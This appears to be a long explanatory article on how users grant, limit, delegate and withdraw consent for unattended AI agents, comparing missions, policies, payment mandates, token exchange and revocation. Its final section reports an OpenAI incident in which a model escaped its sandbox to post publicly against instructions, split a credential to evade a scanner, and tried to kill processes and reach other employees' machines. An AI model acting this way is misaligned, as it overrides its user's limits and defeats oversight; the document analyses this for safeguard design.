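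The combined effect of several permissions is harder to work out than a total price. Access to a user's calendar, contacts and outgoing mail may each be harmless, but together they let an agent write to everyone the user is due to meet. A list of past approvals would include all three permissions without making that consequence obvious. The statements in the Consent Ledger address this problem, at least when the monitor can work out how the permissions combine.

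Hardt's recommendation is also not a requirement, and an agent could avoid a display limited to one mission by starting several. He acknowledges that separate missions erode consent in the same way. The European payment rules offer a useful model because they count small purchases across shops. A bank may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to €30 only if the earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. A person server could keep a similar count across all of an agent's missions and ask the traveler to review the whole list once the count passed a limit.

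## Consent given in advance

The traveler's phone is on silent, so the agent can buy the $420 seat only if she consented earlier. Most unattended work also depends on consent given in advance, because people hand tasks to background agents so that they don't have to be there.

On Monday, however, she didn't know that the airline would cancel her flight, which seats would remain or what they would cost. She could have told the agent to "sort out any problem with my trip". That covers nearly everything that might happen, including many things she would refuse if asked. Security engineers prefer least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An instruction to buy one seat on flight EX 218 for $420 would satisfy the principle, but she couldn't have written it on Monday. Useful advance consent has to fall somewhere between these two instructions. Suppose she chose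 "rebook if cancelled, up to $500".

### Agreeing to background operation

She also has to agree that the agent may run while she is away. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* proposes that this require an affirmative choice, so a company couldn't switch the feature on in a software update.

The proposal also covers agents that remain after finishing a task. The user can require the agent to leave, along with its scheduled jobs. She can let it stay but forbid it to start anything unless she asks. Or she can let it start things within its original task but keep it out of new applications and accounts. The second option fits poorly with an agent that watches a trip, because it rules out monitoring and scheduled actions, which make up most of that task. Presumably her request on Monday counts as asking for those. It wouldn't cover hotel deals that the agent starts sending her in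 November.

One of the study's prototypes shows how software could enforce such a choice. In its scenario, a user agrees to let a productivity assistant open files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks her behavior in the background. Normally the assistant could use both immediately. The prototype instead checks every tool call against a record of the tool categories she agreed to, and the new tools stay off until she approves them. Because it checks only the category, it probably wouldn't catch a far more powerful search tool added under "web search".

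Current products often leave users guessing. The researchers audited the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026 and found that only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default. They also report that Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions in place of the user. (The audit covers what companies document, and the researchers didn't test whether the settings work.)

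Agreeing to let the agent run in the background still doesn't determine what it may do there. The traveler could turn on background operation without ever having thought about a $420 seat.

### From a sentence to an enforced limit

Software has to turn an instruction such as "up to $500" into something it can check before it can stop a purchase that exceeds the limit. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner sort 21 proposed permission systems by how they handle three stages of this process. Some systems offer more than one method at a stage.

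| Stage | What happens | Common methods among the 21 systems | "Up to $500" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The user states a rule | Plain language (6), a fixed list of options (5), no user input at all (5) | She types the sentence |
| Derivation | The system turns her input into an internal rule | Using it exactly as entered (9), a model's prediction from the request or context (7), a model's translation of her rule (4) | A model writes "amount ≤ 500" |
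| Enforcement | Something checks the agent's actions against the rule | Ordinary code (12), a model's judgment (3), code that a model writes anew for each task (3) | Code compares the price with 500 |

A rule can fail at any of the three. Her sentence doesn't define "cancelled". The model that translates it might apply the limit to each payment when she meant the whole trip. The code might check purchases from the airline but miss those from a travel reseller. If the translation is wrong, reliable code will enforce the wrong rule every time.

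Michael and Roesner identify three recurring aims in the research: low effort for the user, a formally defined specification, and deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer to the same action. By their count, 12 systems are designed for low effort, 11 for formal specifications and 12 for deterministic enforcement, but none fully combines all three. They say AC4A and PRUDENTIA come close, but AC4A lacks a concrete formalism and leaves enforcement to the tools' developers, while PRUDENTIA prompts the user too often.

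But their own lists seem to contain an exception. They place a system called FORGE under plain-language rules, formal specifications and deterministic enforcement, and don't explain why it falls short. It may fall short because a language model translates the user's text into the formal policy, so any guarantee begins only after that translation. If so, their conclusion holds in a slightly different form, in which a user can write a casual sentence and get a precise, dependable rule but can't be sure it's the rule she meant.

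### Four forms of advance consent

#### A mission in plain language

In the AAuth protocol, the agent drafts the advance consent. It sends the person server a mission, which describes the work it intends to do, and the person approves, edits or rejects the mission. In Hardt's example, an agent proposes to plan and book a trip to Japan for two adults, with a budget of "around $5k", and to show them an itinerary before booking. It requests tools for searching the web and for booking flights and hotels. The approved version leaves out both booking tools, so the agent is supposed to ask before it uses either.

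After approval, the person server stores the mission and computes a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. The tokens the agent obtains under the mission include this hash, so nobody can later attach them to a different description. The mission can have an end date, after which the server must treat it as terminated.

Enforcement relies on judgment. The server, or a supervisor it has delegated the decision to, compares each token request the agent makes under the mission with the description and a log of the agent's earlier requests. The airline never sees the description. Hardt chose to rely on judgment because, he argues, a policy engine can establish whether an agent has permission to read a calendar but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. He also thinks machine-readable alternatives don't scale. The structured details in RFC 9396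 require clients and servers to agree on types and fields, which works for one service but becomes unmanageable across arbitrary ones.

He is probably right about the weekend trip, but his argument is weaker for a spending cap. Checking a price against $500 is arithmetic, and a supervisor reading a page of prose could miss the number. AAuth lets a person server add fields to a mission, so the server could store the cap as a number and have code check it, leaving the rest to judgment.

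The mission also constrains the agent less than it may appear to. The agent may request access to services that aren't on the approved list if the person server's policy allows it. If the airline handles authorization itself, the person server isn't involved, and the agent could buy a seat that the mission doesn't cover.

When the work no longer fits the description, the agent should propose an update or a new mission, which may mean waiting for the person. The approval response can indicate that the server is able to reach her, but only at the moment of approval. A response from Monday afternoon doesn't show whether she can be reached at 03:10 on Thursday.

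#### A structured policy

A plain-language instruction can fail badly when only the agent's model interprets it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

With a structured policy, the user fills in conditions, and code outside the model applies them to each tool call. Some systems offer the choices "always", "once" and "never", as phones do for app permissions. Progent lets the user write conditions on tools and choose among three responses to a violation. AgentSpec accepts arbitrary code, which gives the user complete freedom, but most travelers couldn't use it.

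When no rule in the user's policy covers an action, the outcome depends on the system's default. A system that blocks the action or asks the user can handle cases she didn't foresee, but one that allows it treats anything she forgot to forbid as permitted.

Yan built a version for people without a technical background. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for consequences such as spending money or deleting something. A language model reads each tool's name and description and labels its likely consequences. Ordinary code then applies the rules, choosing the strictest if several match and asking the user if none does. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the model's instructions, including some chosen to be difficult, the model's labels exactly matched those of human annotators 69% of the time. In a simulation across all 120 labeled tools, "never" rules failed to block 14% of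 the tools they should have blocked, and blocked 4% of the tools they shouldn't have.

Sending uncertain cases to the user only reduced the misses to 11%, because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence. Yan concludes that the labeling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself. The labeling also can't express the traveler's rule, because it applies one label to the whole tool, so a $42 purchase and a $4,200 purchase through the same tool get the same label.

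#### An administrator's grant

In a company, an administrator can approve an agent once for everyone, and employees may never see a request. AAuth allows for this by defining the "person" behind an agent as the user or organization accountable for its actions. A company can run the agents' identity service, the person server and the access server for its internal systems as one bundle. Hardt leaves the administrator's exact powers over missions to a companion specification that is not yet published.

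The company's servers enforce the grant. A request that exceeds the grant fails or goes to a manager, for example through the AuthZEN approval process. An outside service such as the airline still applies its own policy, which may include terms agreed with the company.

One carefully tested rule is likely to be better than hundreds written by busy employees, but it can't suit every employee. In Michael and Roesner's example, a rule lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. This gets in the way of a user who wants to book through a specialist travel service, and it doesn't protect a user who never wants to share her passport details.

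If the traveler is on a business trip, her employer can properly decide to spend $420 on a new seat, but the administrator's grant doesn't establish whether she'd rather fly at midnight or go home. The grant works best as an upper limit, with the traveler's own rule governing what the agent does within it. If she hasn't set a rule, no one has consented to the journey, even though the company has consented to the expense.

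#### A signed payment mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's consent in signed digital documents that businesses can check before a payment is made. The two kinds are the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys, and the Payment Mandate, which covers how it pays. Each can be open, meaning it contains constraints, or closed, meaning it authorizes one specific transaction.

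| | Person present | Person absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user approves | The final checkout and its payment | Constraints on an acceptable checkout and payment |
| Who approves the final transaction | The user | The shopping agent, on the basis of her constraints |
| What the businesses verify | Closed mandates | Closed mandates |

For the flight, the exchange with the person absent would run roughly like this:

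1. On Monday the traveler signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. According to the payments company Eco, the first can restrict the merchants and the items, so hers might name the airline and one replacement seat. The AP2 overview gives a budget and a choice of payment instruments as examples for the second, so she could add $500 and a particular card.
2. On Thursday the agent finds the seat, and the airline prepares a checkout for $420.
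3. The agent creates closed mandates for exactly that checkout and approves them on her behalf.
4. The company that provides her payment credentials verifies the Payment Mandate, along with the card network if one is involved, and releases a credential.
5. The airline confirms that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it created, then takes the payment. The parties get signed receipts.

With the person present, step 1 disappears and the traveler herself approves the transaction in step 3.

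A mandate has the strongest enforcement of the four forms, because companies outside the agent's control can refuse the payment. That enforcement depends on somebody comparing the closed mandates with the constraints in the open ones. On its own, a closed mandate for $900 looks valid even if she signed a $500 limit.

The agent can also choose freely within the constraints. Seats at $420 and $495 would both satisfy her mandate, and nothing stops the agent from buying the worse one. The mandate covers only the purchase, so it doesn't authorize the agent to cancel her hotel or send her passport number. It also can't prevent a purchase from a shop that accepts a stored card without asking for a mandate.

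### A $420 fare with a $120 baggage fee

The traveler's rule covers the $420 seat. But suppose the fare doesn't include a checked bag, and she packed a suitcase because her original ticket did. Checking it costs $120, which brings the total to $540. "Up to $500" might refer to the seat or to everything, and she didn't specify which because she wasn't thinking about bags on Monday.

| Form | Who writes it | What enforces it | What happens outside it | The $540 rebooking |
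| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | The agent drafts it, and the user approves or edits it | A judgment at the person server | The server asks her, refuses or accepts an update | Depends on whether the supervisor counts the bag |
| Structured policy | The user, sometimes through a model's translation | Code between the model and its tools | The default applies, which should be to ask or block | Fails if the code checks the total, passes if it checks only the fare |
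| Administrator's grant | An administrator | The company's servers | Refusal, or a request to a manager | May pass under a separate baggage allowance |
| Payment mandate | The user signs the constraints | Businesses that verify the mandates | They reject the payment | Fails as one checkout with a $500 budget |

The answer is clearest for the payment mandate, if the airline puts the seat and the bag into one checkout. The AP2 guide to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping, describes a merchant-signed checkout that lists the items and breaks down the total, including tax and shipping. A verifier can compare $540 with $500 without knowing anything about baggage fees.

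The agent can get past the $500 limit by splitting the purchase. It buys the seat for $420 at 03:12 and the bag for $120 at 03:14, and each payment is under the limit. This can happen without malice, since many airlines sell bags separately after the booking. Only a running total catches it, so some party has to keep a record of the first payment. A policy that checks each tool call in isolation has the same weakness.

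The agent could also buy the seat alone, which satisfies every version of the rule. This is fine if she can leave the suitcase behind, but a poor outcome if it contains her conference equipment.

A better rule would settle most of this beforehand:

```
when:    the airline reports my flight as cancelled
allow:   one seat on the same route, arriving on Thursday
limit:   $500 in total, including taxes, fees and bags
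if over: ask me about the full price
no reply: buy the seat without a bag if it fits the limit
until:   end of Thursday
```

Her rules take a few minutes to write and still miss cases. They don't cover a nine-hour delay, because that isn't a cancellation. She might also be happy to spend more than $500 if the airline refunds the original ticket. Adding more rules mainly helps with problems she can foresee. A template written by someone who has seen thousands of cancelled trips would probably serve her better than rules she writes herself.

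### An experiment with user-written rules

People often propose policies as a remedy for approval fatigue, because one rule can replace many prompts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and an evening wrap-up. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for.

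One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model that had seen the task either allowed each action or asked the participant. The third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
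| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups completed most of the required actions and felt about equally in control.

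The main reason is that people mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest example. Every action involving it in the scripted day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't have known what the day would contain when they set the rule, and wanting to keep the choice open was reasonable.

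The participants' rules also account for only part of the saving in prompts. Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran without a prompt whatever the participant chose. The rules could affect only the other 13, and participants still got an average of 10.9 prompts. So the rules removed about two prompts per participant, and the interface's design removed the other five. After adjustment, total time was 13 seconds shorter than when participants approved every action, but that estimate is compatible with no saving. Yan expects the saving to grow with use, since people set the rules only once. That's plausible, but the experiment lasted about 11 minutes and couldn't test it.

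#### If nobody had answered

Unlike the traveler, all of the participants were awake and looking at the screen. Yan's counts allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if they had written the same rules and gone to bed, with every unanswered prompt treated as a refusal. In the group with rules, only 15 of 245 overreach actions (about 6%) would have run, but half of the required actions would have been blocked because they needed an answer. With automatic review, none of the overreach actions and 8 of the 11 required actions would have run.

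An "ask" rule protects an absent user quite well but leaves half the work undone. Protection was weak in the experiment because people answered the prompts. With an unattended agent, the same rules would mostly stall the agent and leave the user a long list of questions to answer in the morning.

#### What the result supports

The experiment counts against the claim that letting people write policies cures approval fatigue, but it doesn't show that policies in general fail. The four categories were very coarse, and participants might have made firm decisions more often about "messages to people I've written to before" than about "send or publish information". The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show why participants with rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already taken precautions. The higher approval rate might also partly reflect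 who was asked, since participants who chose "never" got no prompts for those actions. This selection doesn't explain the weaker blocking overall, because that measure counts every overreach action.

Other reasons for caution are that no real money or data was at stake and that Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after the randomized phase. The result was similar among the randomized participants alone, though, with the rules group blocking 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved everything.

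Yan suggests showing people, before they choose an "ask" rule, how often it will interrupt them, and using their repeated answers to propose narrower rules for them to confirm. Both ideas seem sensible. A third suggestion is a short countdown before a reversible action so that the user can cancel it, but a user who is asleep can't cancel, so the action would in effect be approved automatically.

### Asking only about unusual actions

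The automatic review in Yan's experiment is a form of risk-based escalation, in which routine actions proceed and unusual or risky ones trigger a question. The traveler's agent searches for flights without asking her, but it asks through a channel such as CIBA before spending $540.

In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, the user sorts tasks into tiers based on how sensitive the data is, how serious the consequences are and whether she could reverse them. The agent in a travel-booking prototype searches for flights, holds a hotel room, buys a nonrefundable ticket and sends the user's passport details to the airline. For each type of action, the user decides whether the agent may proceed without asking her. If she hasn't decided, the agent must ask. If she isn't there to answer, it must leave the decision for her or decline the task. It may never express a preference on her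 behalf.

Fixed tiers are predictable, but like Yan's categories, they are crude. A $20 bus ticket and a $2,000 flight may both be nonrefundable purchases. A language model can take the task into account, as one did in the experiment when it flagged all seven overreach actions. But it worked from neutral descriptions that Yan had written, and nobody was trying to mislead it. Yan cites a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode in which, given deliberately ambiguous prompts, automated permission systems missed some actions they should have escalated.

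The protection depends on both the reviewer and the person. Let *d* be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer flags, and *a* the share of flagged actions that the user approves. The share of harmful actions blocked is then

*d* × (1 − *a*).

In the experiment, *d* was 1 and *a* was 0.461, which gives the 53.9% in the table. The reviewer missed nothing, but almost half of the overreach still went through because participants allowed it. If the reviewer had flagged only 90% and participants had answered the same way, the 53.9% would have dropped to about 49%.

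If the system treats silence as refusal, *a* is zero for a sleeping user and the share blocked is *d*. The outcome then depends on the risk judgment. A harmful action that the reviewer mistakes for a routine one goes through unsupervised, while a harmless action that it flags waits until morning. The agent's own model shouldn't make this judgment, because a prompt injection could mislead it. It is safer for code to enforce the fixed limits and for a separate model to add questions but never remove them.

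Escalation also fails when the user can't answer, and better judgment won't fix that. The events that make an action unusual, such as a cancellation in the middle of the night, often happen at those times. Advance consent helps by letting the agent treat an action she has foreseen as routine. Her rule allows the agent to make a $420 rebooking at 03:10 that would otherwise look suspicious.

With the longer version of the rule, the agent finds at 03:10 that the seat and the bag together exceed the limit, so it asks her to approve the $540 total. She doesn't wake up. Shortly before 04:00, it follows the instruction she wrote for this case and buys the seat alone for $420. At 07:00, she has a seat on the 09:40 flight but still has to make arrangements for her suitcase.

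## Passing authority on, withdrawing it and stopping the agent

The traveler now has a seat but still needs a hotel room. Her agent passes the booking to a specialist agent run by a company she has never dealt with. If the specialist books the wrong room, she'll want to know which program acted, what it was allowed to do and how to stop it. Whether she can find out depends largely on what the specialist's token contains.

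### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a person. With impersonation, the program receives the person's rights, and a service can't tell the program from the person. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service knows that the program represents someone else.

An agent can impersonate a traveler without a stolen password. An authorization server can issue the agent a token that identifies only her, allows only hotel bookings and expires after an hour. Those limits still apply, but the hotel can't tell the agent from the traveler, so it can't set a lower spending limit for software or block the agent without blocking her too.

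A delegation token avoids this by naming both parties. In simplified form, the one her agent holds might contain:

```
{
  "sub":   "traveler-81",
  "act":   { "sub": "trip-agent" },
  "aud":   "https://specialist.example",
  "scope": "hotels.search hotels.book",
  "exp":   "Thursday 05:00"
}
```

The subject ("sub") is the person whose authority the agent is using. The actor ("act") is the program using it. The remaining fields give the permissions, the expiry time and the service that should accept the token.

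Not every system uses the actor field. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in the "client_id" field instead. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegation relationships across different kinds of token, or to classify the actor. So a hotel may learn that a program made the booking but not that it was an AI agent. Jones and colleagues leave it to the authorization server whether to issue a token naming both parties.

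### From the user to a sub-agent

When the specialist contacts the hotel, it becomes the current actor, and the traveler's agent moves one level down:

```
"sub": "traveler-81",
"act": {
  "sub": "hotel-specialist",
  "act": { "sub": "trip-agent" }
}
```

The hotel can read this as the specialist acting for the traveler, with authority it received through her trip agent. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier actors in the list are informational only. The exchange standard doesn't define how to preserve or check the path, so the hotel can't rely on the list being complete. The draft proposes six profiles to fix this.

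AAuth has separate rules for sub-agents, which are helpers that an agent starts itself. Each sub-agent has its own key and identifier, but it can't request access from the person server. Its parent has to request the token for it, and can refuse, narrow the request or limit how often the sub-agent asks. The user consents to the parent and gets no new prompt for each sub-agent. A sub-agent can't have sub-agents of its own. The person server records which parent each sub-agent belongs to, but the tokens that services receive don't show this. That protects some privacy, but a hotel investigating a bad booking would need the person server's help to find out which sub-agent made it.

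### Narrowing authority at each step

The trip agent shouldn't simply pass its own token along, because anyone who obtained a copy could use everything in it. With token exchange, a server issues a narrower one:

1. The trip agent calls the specialist and presents its token.
2. The specialist sends that token to an authorization server, along with one that proves its own identity. It asks for permission to book rooms at one hotel.
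3. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. It can refuse, or issue a token with fewer permissions and a shorter life.
4. The specialist presents the new token to the hotel.

If the hotel uses a different authorization server, the specialist first exchanges its token for a signed grant that the hotel's server accepts.

The alternative is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting a server. South names two such formats, Biscuits and Macaroons. The trip agent could take a token that allows hotel bookings, add the limits "this hotel only" and "until 04:30", and give the restricted version to the specialist. The specialist could add further limits but couldn't remove the existing ones.

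| | Exchange through a server | Restriction offline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay at each handoff | A round trip to the server | Almost none |
| If the server is down | The handoff fails | The handoff still works |
| What the issuer knows | Who asked for each new token | Possibly nothing about the restricted copies |
| After the user withdraws | The server can refuse the next exchange | Existing copies work until they expire or a service learns of the withdrawal |

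South says that exchanging tokens through a server simplifies revocation, which is true for future exchanges. But revoking the trip agent's token doesn't automatically revoke the one the specialist already has, because each exchange, as Jones and colleagues describe it, is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. To revoke both, the server has to record which token led to which and then revoke the specialist's token as well.

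Expiry times are easier to pass down. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires that a delegated permission never outlast the one it came from. If the trip agent's authority ends at 05:00, the specialist's can end at 04:30 but not at 06:00. Long tasks get repeated short renewals, and each renewal leaves a record.

Helpers can exceed a spending limit together even when neither has more authority than its parent. If the traveler sets a total of $500 and her agent gives two helpers a limit of $500 each, they can spend $1,000 between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with two purchasing agents that may each buy one item when the user wanted only one. To prevent overspending, the parent has to divide the budget between the helpers, or some system has to keep a shared total.

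Strict narrowing can also block legitimate work. In Hardt's example, a flight-booking service calls a payment processor to charge a card. Neither the user nor her agent could charge the card directly, so a rule that each step may only pass on a subset of its own permissions would stop the sale. AAuth instead has the person server evaluate each step separately, against the user's mission if there is one. This is more flexible, but limits on money and time are still better enforced in code, as with the $500 cap.

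### Why withdrawal is harder than consent

The traveler gave consent once, through one server, but withdrawing it requires notifying every service that accepts a token based on that consent, including services she has never heard of.

Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves. This is fast, but it doesn't reveal whether the user has withdrawn authority since the token was issued. A service can instead query the authorization server to check whether the token is still valid, which is called introspection. The service then detects a withdrawal at its next check, but each check takes time and fails if the server is down.

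*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes purely offline tokens as extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. One of its remedies is a token that expires after five minutes, so agents must keep refreshing it. Refreshing adds delay, which depends on the depth of the delegation tree if the design allows revocation at any branch.

Software prompts users to consent but usually doesn't prompt them to withdraw consent, so a token can easily remain valid after the reason for granting it has gone. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking users to reauthorize too often causes fatigue and encourages broad "remember my approval" grants. Short-lived tokens avoid this problem if software renews them without asking the user and checks at each renewal that the user hasn't withdrawn consent.

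#### How many more actions can the agent take?

Suppose an agent acts 20 times a minute, and the user withdraws her consent just after it receives a new token. If the service never rechecks the token, the maximum number of further actions is

*v* × *T*,

where *v* is the number of actions per minute and *T* is the token's remaining life in minutes. A token limited to *n* uses allows at most *n* more actions, however fast the agent is.

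| Token | Further actions at 20 a minute | Further actions at 200 a minute | Renewals per hour at 20 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour, never rechecked | 1,200 | 12,000 | 1 |
| Five minutes | 100 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 50 uses | At most 50 | At most 50 | 24 |

These are worst cases. If she withdraws at a random point in the token's life, the average is about half as many.

The formulas come from *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), which argues that security for agents should account for their speed. The paper's simulations match the limits exactly in the simplest scenario, which supports the arithmetic but is little evidence of how real services would behave. The limit of 50 applies to each permission separately, so four helpers with 50 uses each could together take 200 more actions.

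A use limit alone gives less protection against a slow agent than a short expiry time does. An agent that acts six times an hour would need more than eight hours to use up 50 actions, but a five-minute token would let it take only about one. A token with both limits allows no more than the smaller of *v* × *T* and *n*. A use limit also requires someone to count the uses, which is harder if several services accept the same token. Nor does limiting the agent to 50 actions limit the harm each can do, since one action could send a message to everyone in her address book.

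### Revocation signals and AAuth's cascade

Services can cut the delay by notifying each other. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one service send others security events, such as a revoked user session or an account that looks compromised. If a signal arrives and takes effect within ten seconds, an agent acting 20 times a minute can take about three more actions.

Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive such a signal to enforce it without undue delay and to stop using cached tokens that are no longer valid. But they make subscribing optional, so a hotel that never subscribed will keep accepting the token without violating their draft.

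AAuth builds the notification into the protocol. Suppose the traveler wakes at 07:00, dislikes what her agent is doing with hotels and ends the trip's mission at her person server:

1. The person server marks the mission as revoked and denies all further token requests under it.
2. It should also revoke the tokens it has already issued for the mission, by calling the revocation endpoint of each service that accepts them.
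3. If a service has its own access server, the person server sends the revocation there, and the access server has to revoke the tokens it issued as a result.
4. The person server's records also show which tokens the specialist obtained on the strength of her agent's token. When it revokes the original, it should revoke those too.
5. Each server records the revocation before it contacts anyone else, and replies once every call it made has succeeded or failed.

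The reply means the cascade is over, but some services may still accept the tokens. A hotel may have no revocation endpoint ("revocation_unsupported") or may not respond ("revocation_unavailable"). The person server can try an unresponsive hotel again later. It may tell the traveler which services it failed to reach, but Hardt doesn't require this. He probably should, because a screen that shows only "Access revoked" would lead her to think that no service still accepts the tokens.

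If no revocation reaches a service, the agent's access ends only when its token expires. Tokens issued for a particular service last at most an hour, and an agent's identity token presented directly to a service should last no more than 24 hours. At 20 actions a minute, an agent could take 28,800 actions in 24 hours. Hardt recommends shorter lifetimes where access has to end immediately.

Revoking a token also doesn't stop the program. The agent may still have local files, a scheduled job for 08:00 or a stored password for another service. The host application has to end the process, its helper processes and its timers. South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and all its access. A revoked agent that is still registered might obtain a new token.

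### What withdrawal can't undo

According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the effect of revoking access depends on how far an operation has progressed. If the specialist hasn't yet sent the hotel booking, revoking its access prevents the booking. If the hotel has already confirmed a nonrefundable room, the traveler can stop further bookings, but she is still bound by the contract unless she can cancel it under the hotel's terms or any legal right of withdrawal.

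A booking is harder to handle when the specialist has sent the request but the hotel hasn't answered. If the specialist tries again, the hotel may reject the second request as a duplicate without revealing whether the first one succeeded. The specialist should therefore record the request, the authorization it used and the fact that the outcome is unknown. It would be sensible to ask the hotel about the booking before trying another hotel, since she could otherwise end up with two rooms.

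Sharing information is harder to undo, because there is often nothing to cancel. If the specialist has sent her passport number to three hotels, revoking its authority can stop it from sending the number to a fourth. She can ask the three to delete it, but she has to trust that they do. A rule set beforehand protects her better if it lets the agent share the number only after a hotel has confirmed a room and only if the hotel needs it.

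### Several users and people nobody asked

In the cases so far, one person has given consent and could withdraw it. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The officer is allowed to see everyone's salary, but most people in the channel are not. If the agent uses the officer's permissions, it can reveal salaries to people who have no right to see them, even though the officer agreed to let it read the data.

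In this case the agent should use only information that everyone in the channel may see, which is the intersection of their permissions. South says agents have no standard way to respect this intersection. It may be very small in a large channel. It also changes when someone joins, and the new member may be able to read the agent's earlier answers.

An action that binds several people needs consent from each of them. If the traveler and her partner are on the same booking, she can agree to a new seat for herself, but she can't agree to a midnight flight for him unless he has let her decide. AAuth requires each agent to belong to one person or organization, but that doesn't establish that the partner agreed. If he later withdraws his consent, the agent should lose access to his accounts and stop acting for him, but it can keep working for her.

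Bystanders are an even harder case because they often don't know the agent exists. When the traveler lets it read her mailbox, OAuth requires only her consent, although the messages contain other people's addresses, plans and perhaps illnesses. Her consent seems a reasonable basis for letting the agent read mail people sent her, but it is a much weaker basis for giving a hotel a colleague's phone number as an emergency contact. The agent should ask the colleague first or leave the field blank. A scope such as "read mail" can't distinguish between these uses, so the host needs a separate rule about what the agent may share from the mailbox.

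Oversight can affect bystanders. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a security agent that monitors household devices and must itself be monitored, which creates records that others could misuse. Guests in the house may appear in those records without their consent.

### Monitoring and interruption

Monitoring doesn't depend on the agent asking a question, so it can catch actions that nobody thought to require approval for.

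OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes why the company added such monitoring. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's own instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability, got out and posted its work publicly.

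OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. Six later record-setting entries cite the post, one of them submitted by another company's model.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces that the code rejoined when it ran, and its output explicitly stated that the purpose was to get past the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence produces a result nobody would approve.

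#### How OpenAI restored access

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes before restoring it for limited use. The company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, gave users a better view of each session, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can then inspect the session and let it continue if the alarm was false.

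OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. As of July 20, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

This is useful evidence that monitoring can help, but it is hard to tell how much. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and it judged the severity itself. The model also might not have attempted the same misbehavior again in the replays. OpenAI changed both the model's training and the monitoring, so the weeks without a serious problem can't be credited to the monitor alone.

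Some of the misses also seem less minor than the label suggests. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm, but the monitor hadn't prevented it. In another, the model connected without good reason to other machines belonging to its user, and tried but failed to reach machines belonging to other employees, who had no part in the session.

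#### What monitoring misses

A monitor can't review what it doesn't receive, such as the hotel specialist's tool calls. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that an agent may act faster than a person can review, or describe its work so confidently that the person trusts it too much. An automated monitor is fast enough but may miss some problems itself. The split credential shows that a capable model can learn to work around a safeguard.

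Even a good monitor needs time to recognize a problem. If it takes 30 seconds, an agent acting 20 times a minute will have taken ten more actions. Irreversible actions therefore still need to be checked by approval or a fixed rule before they run. Monitoring is more useful for long sequences of small steps, which approval prompts handle badly.

#### Who has to be awake

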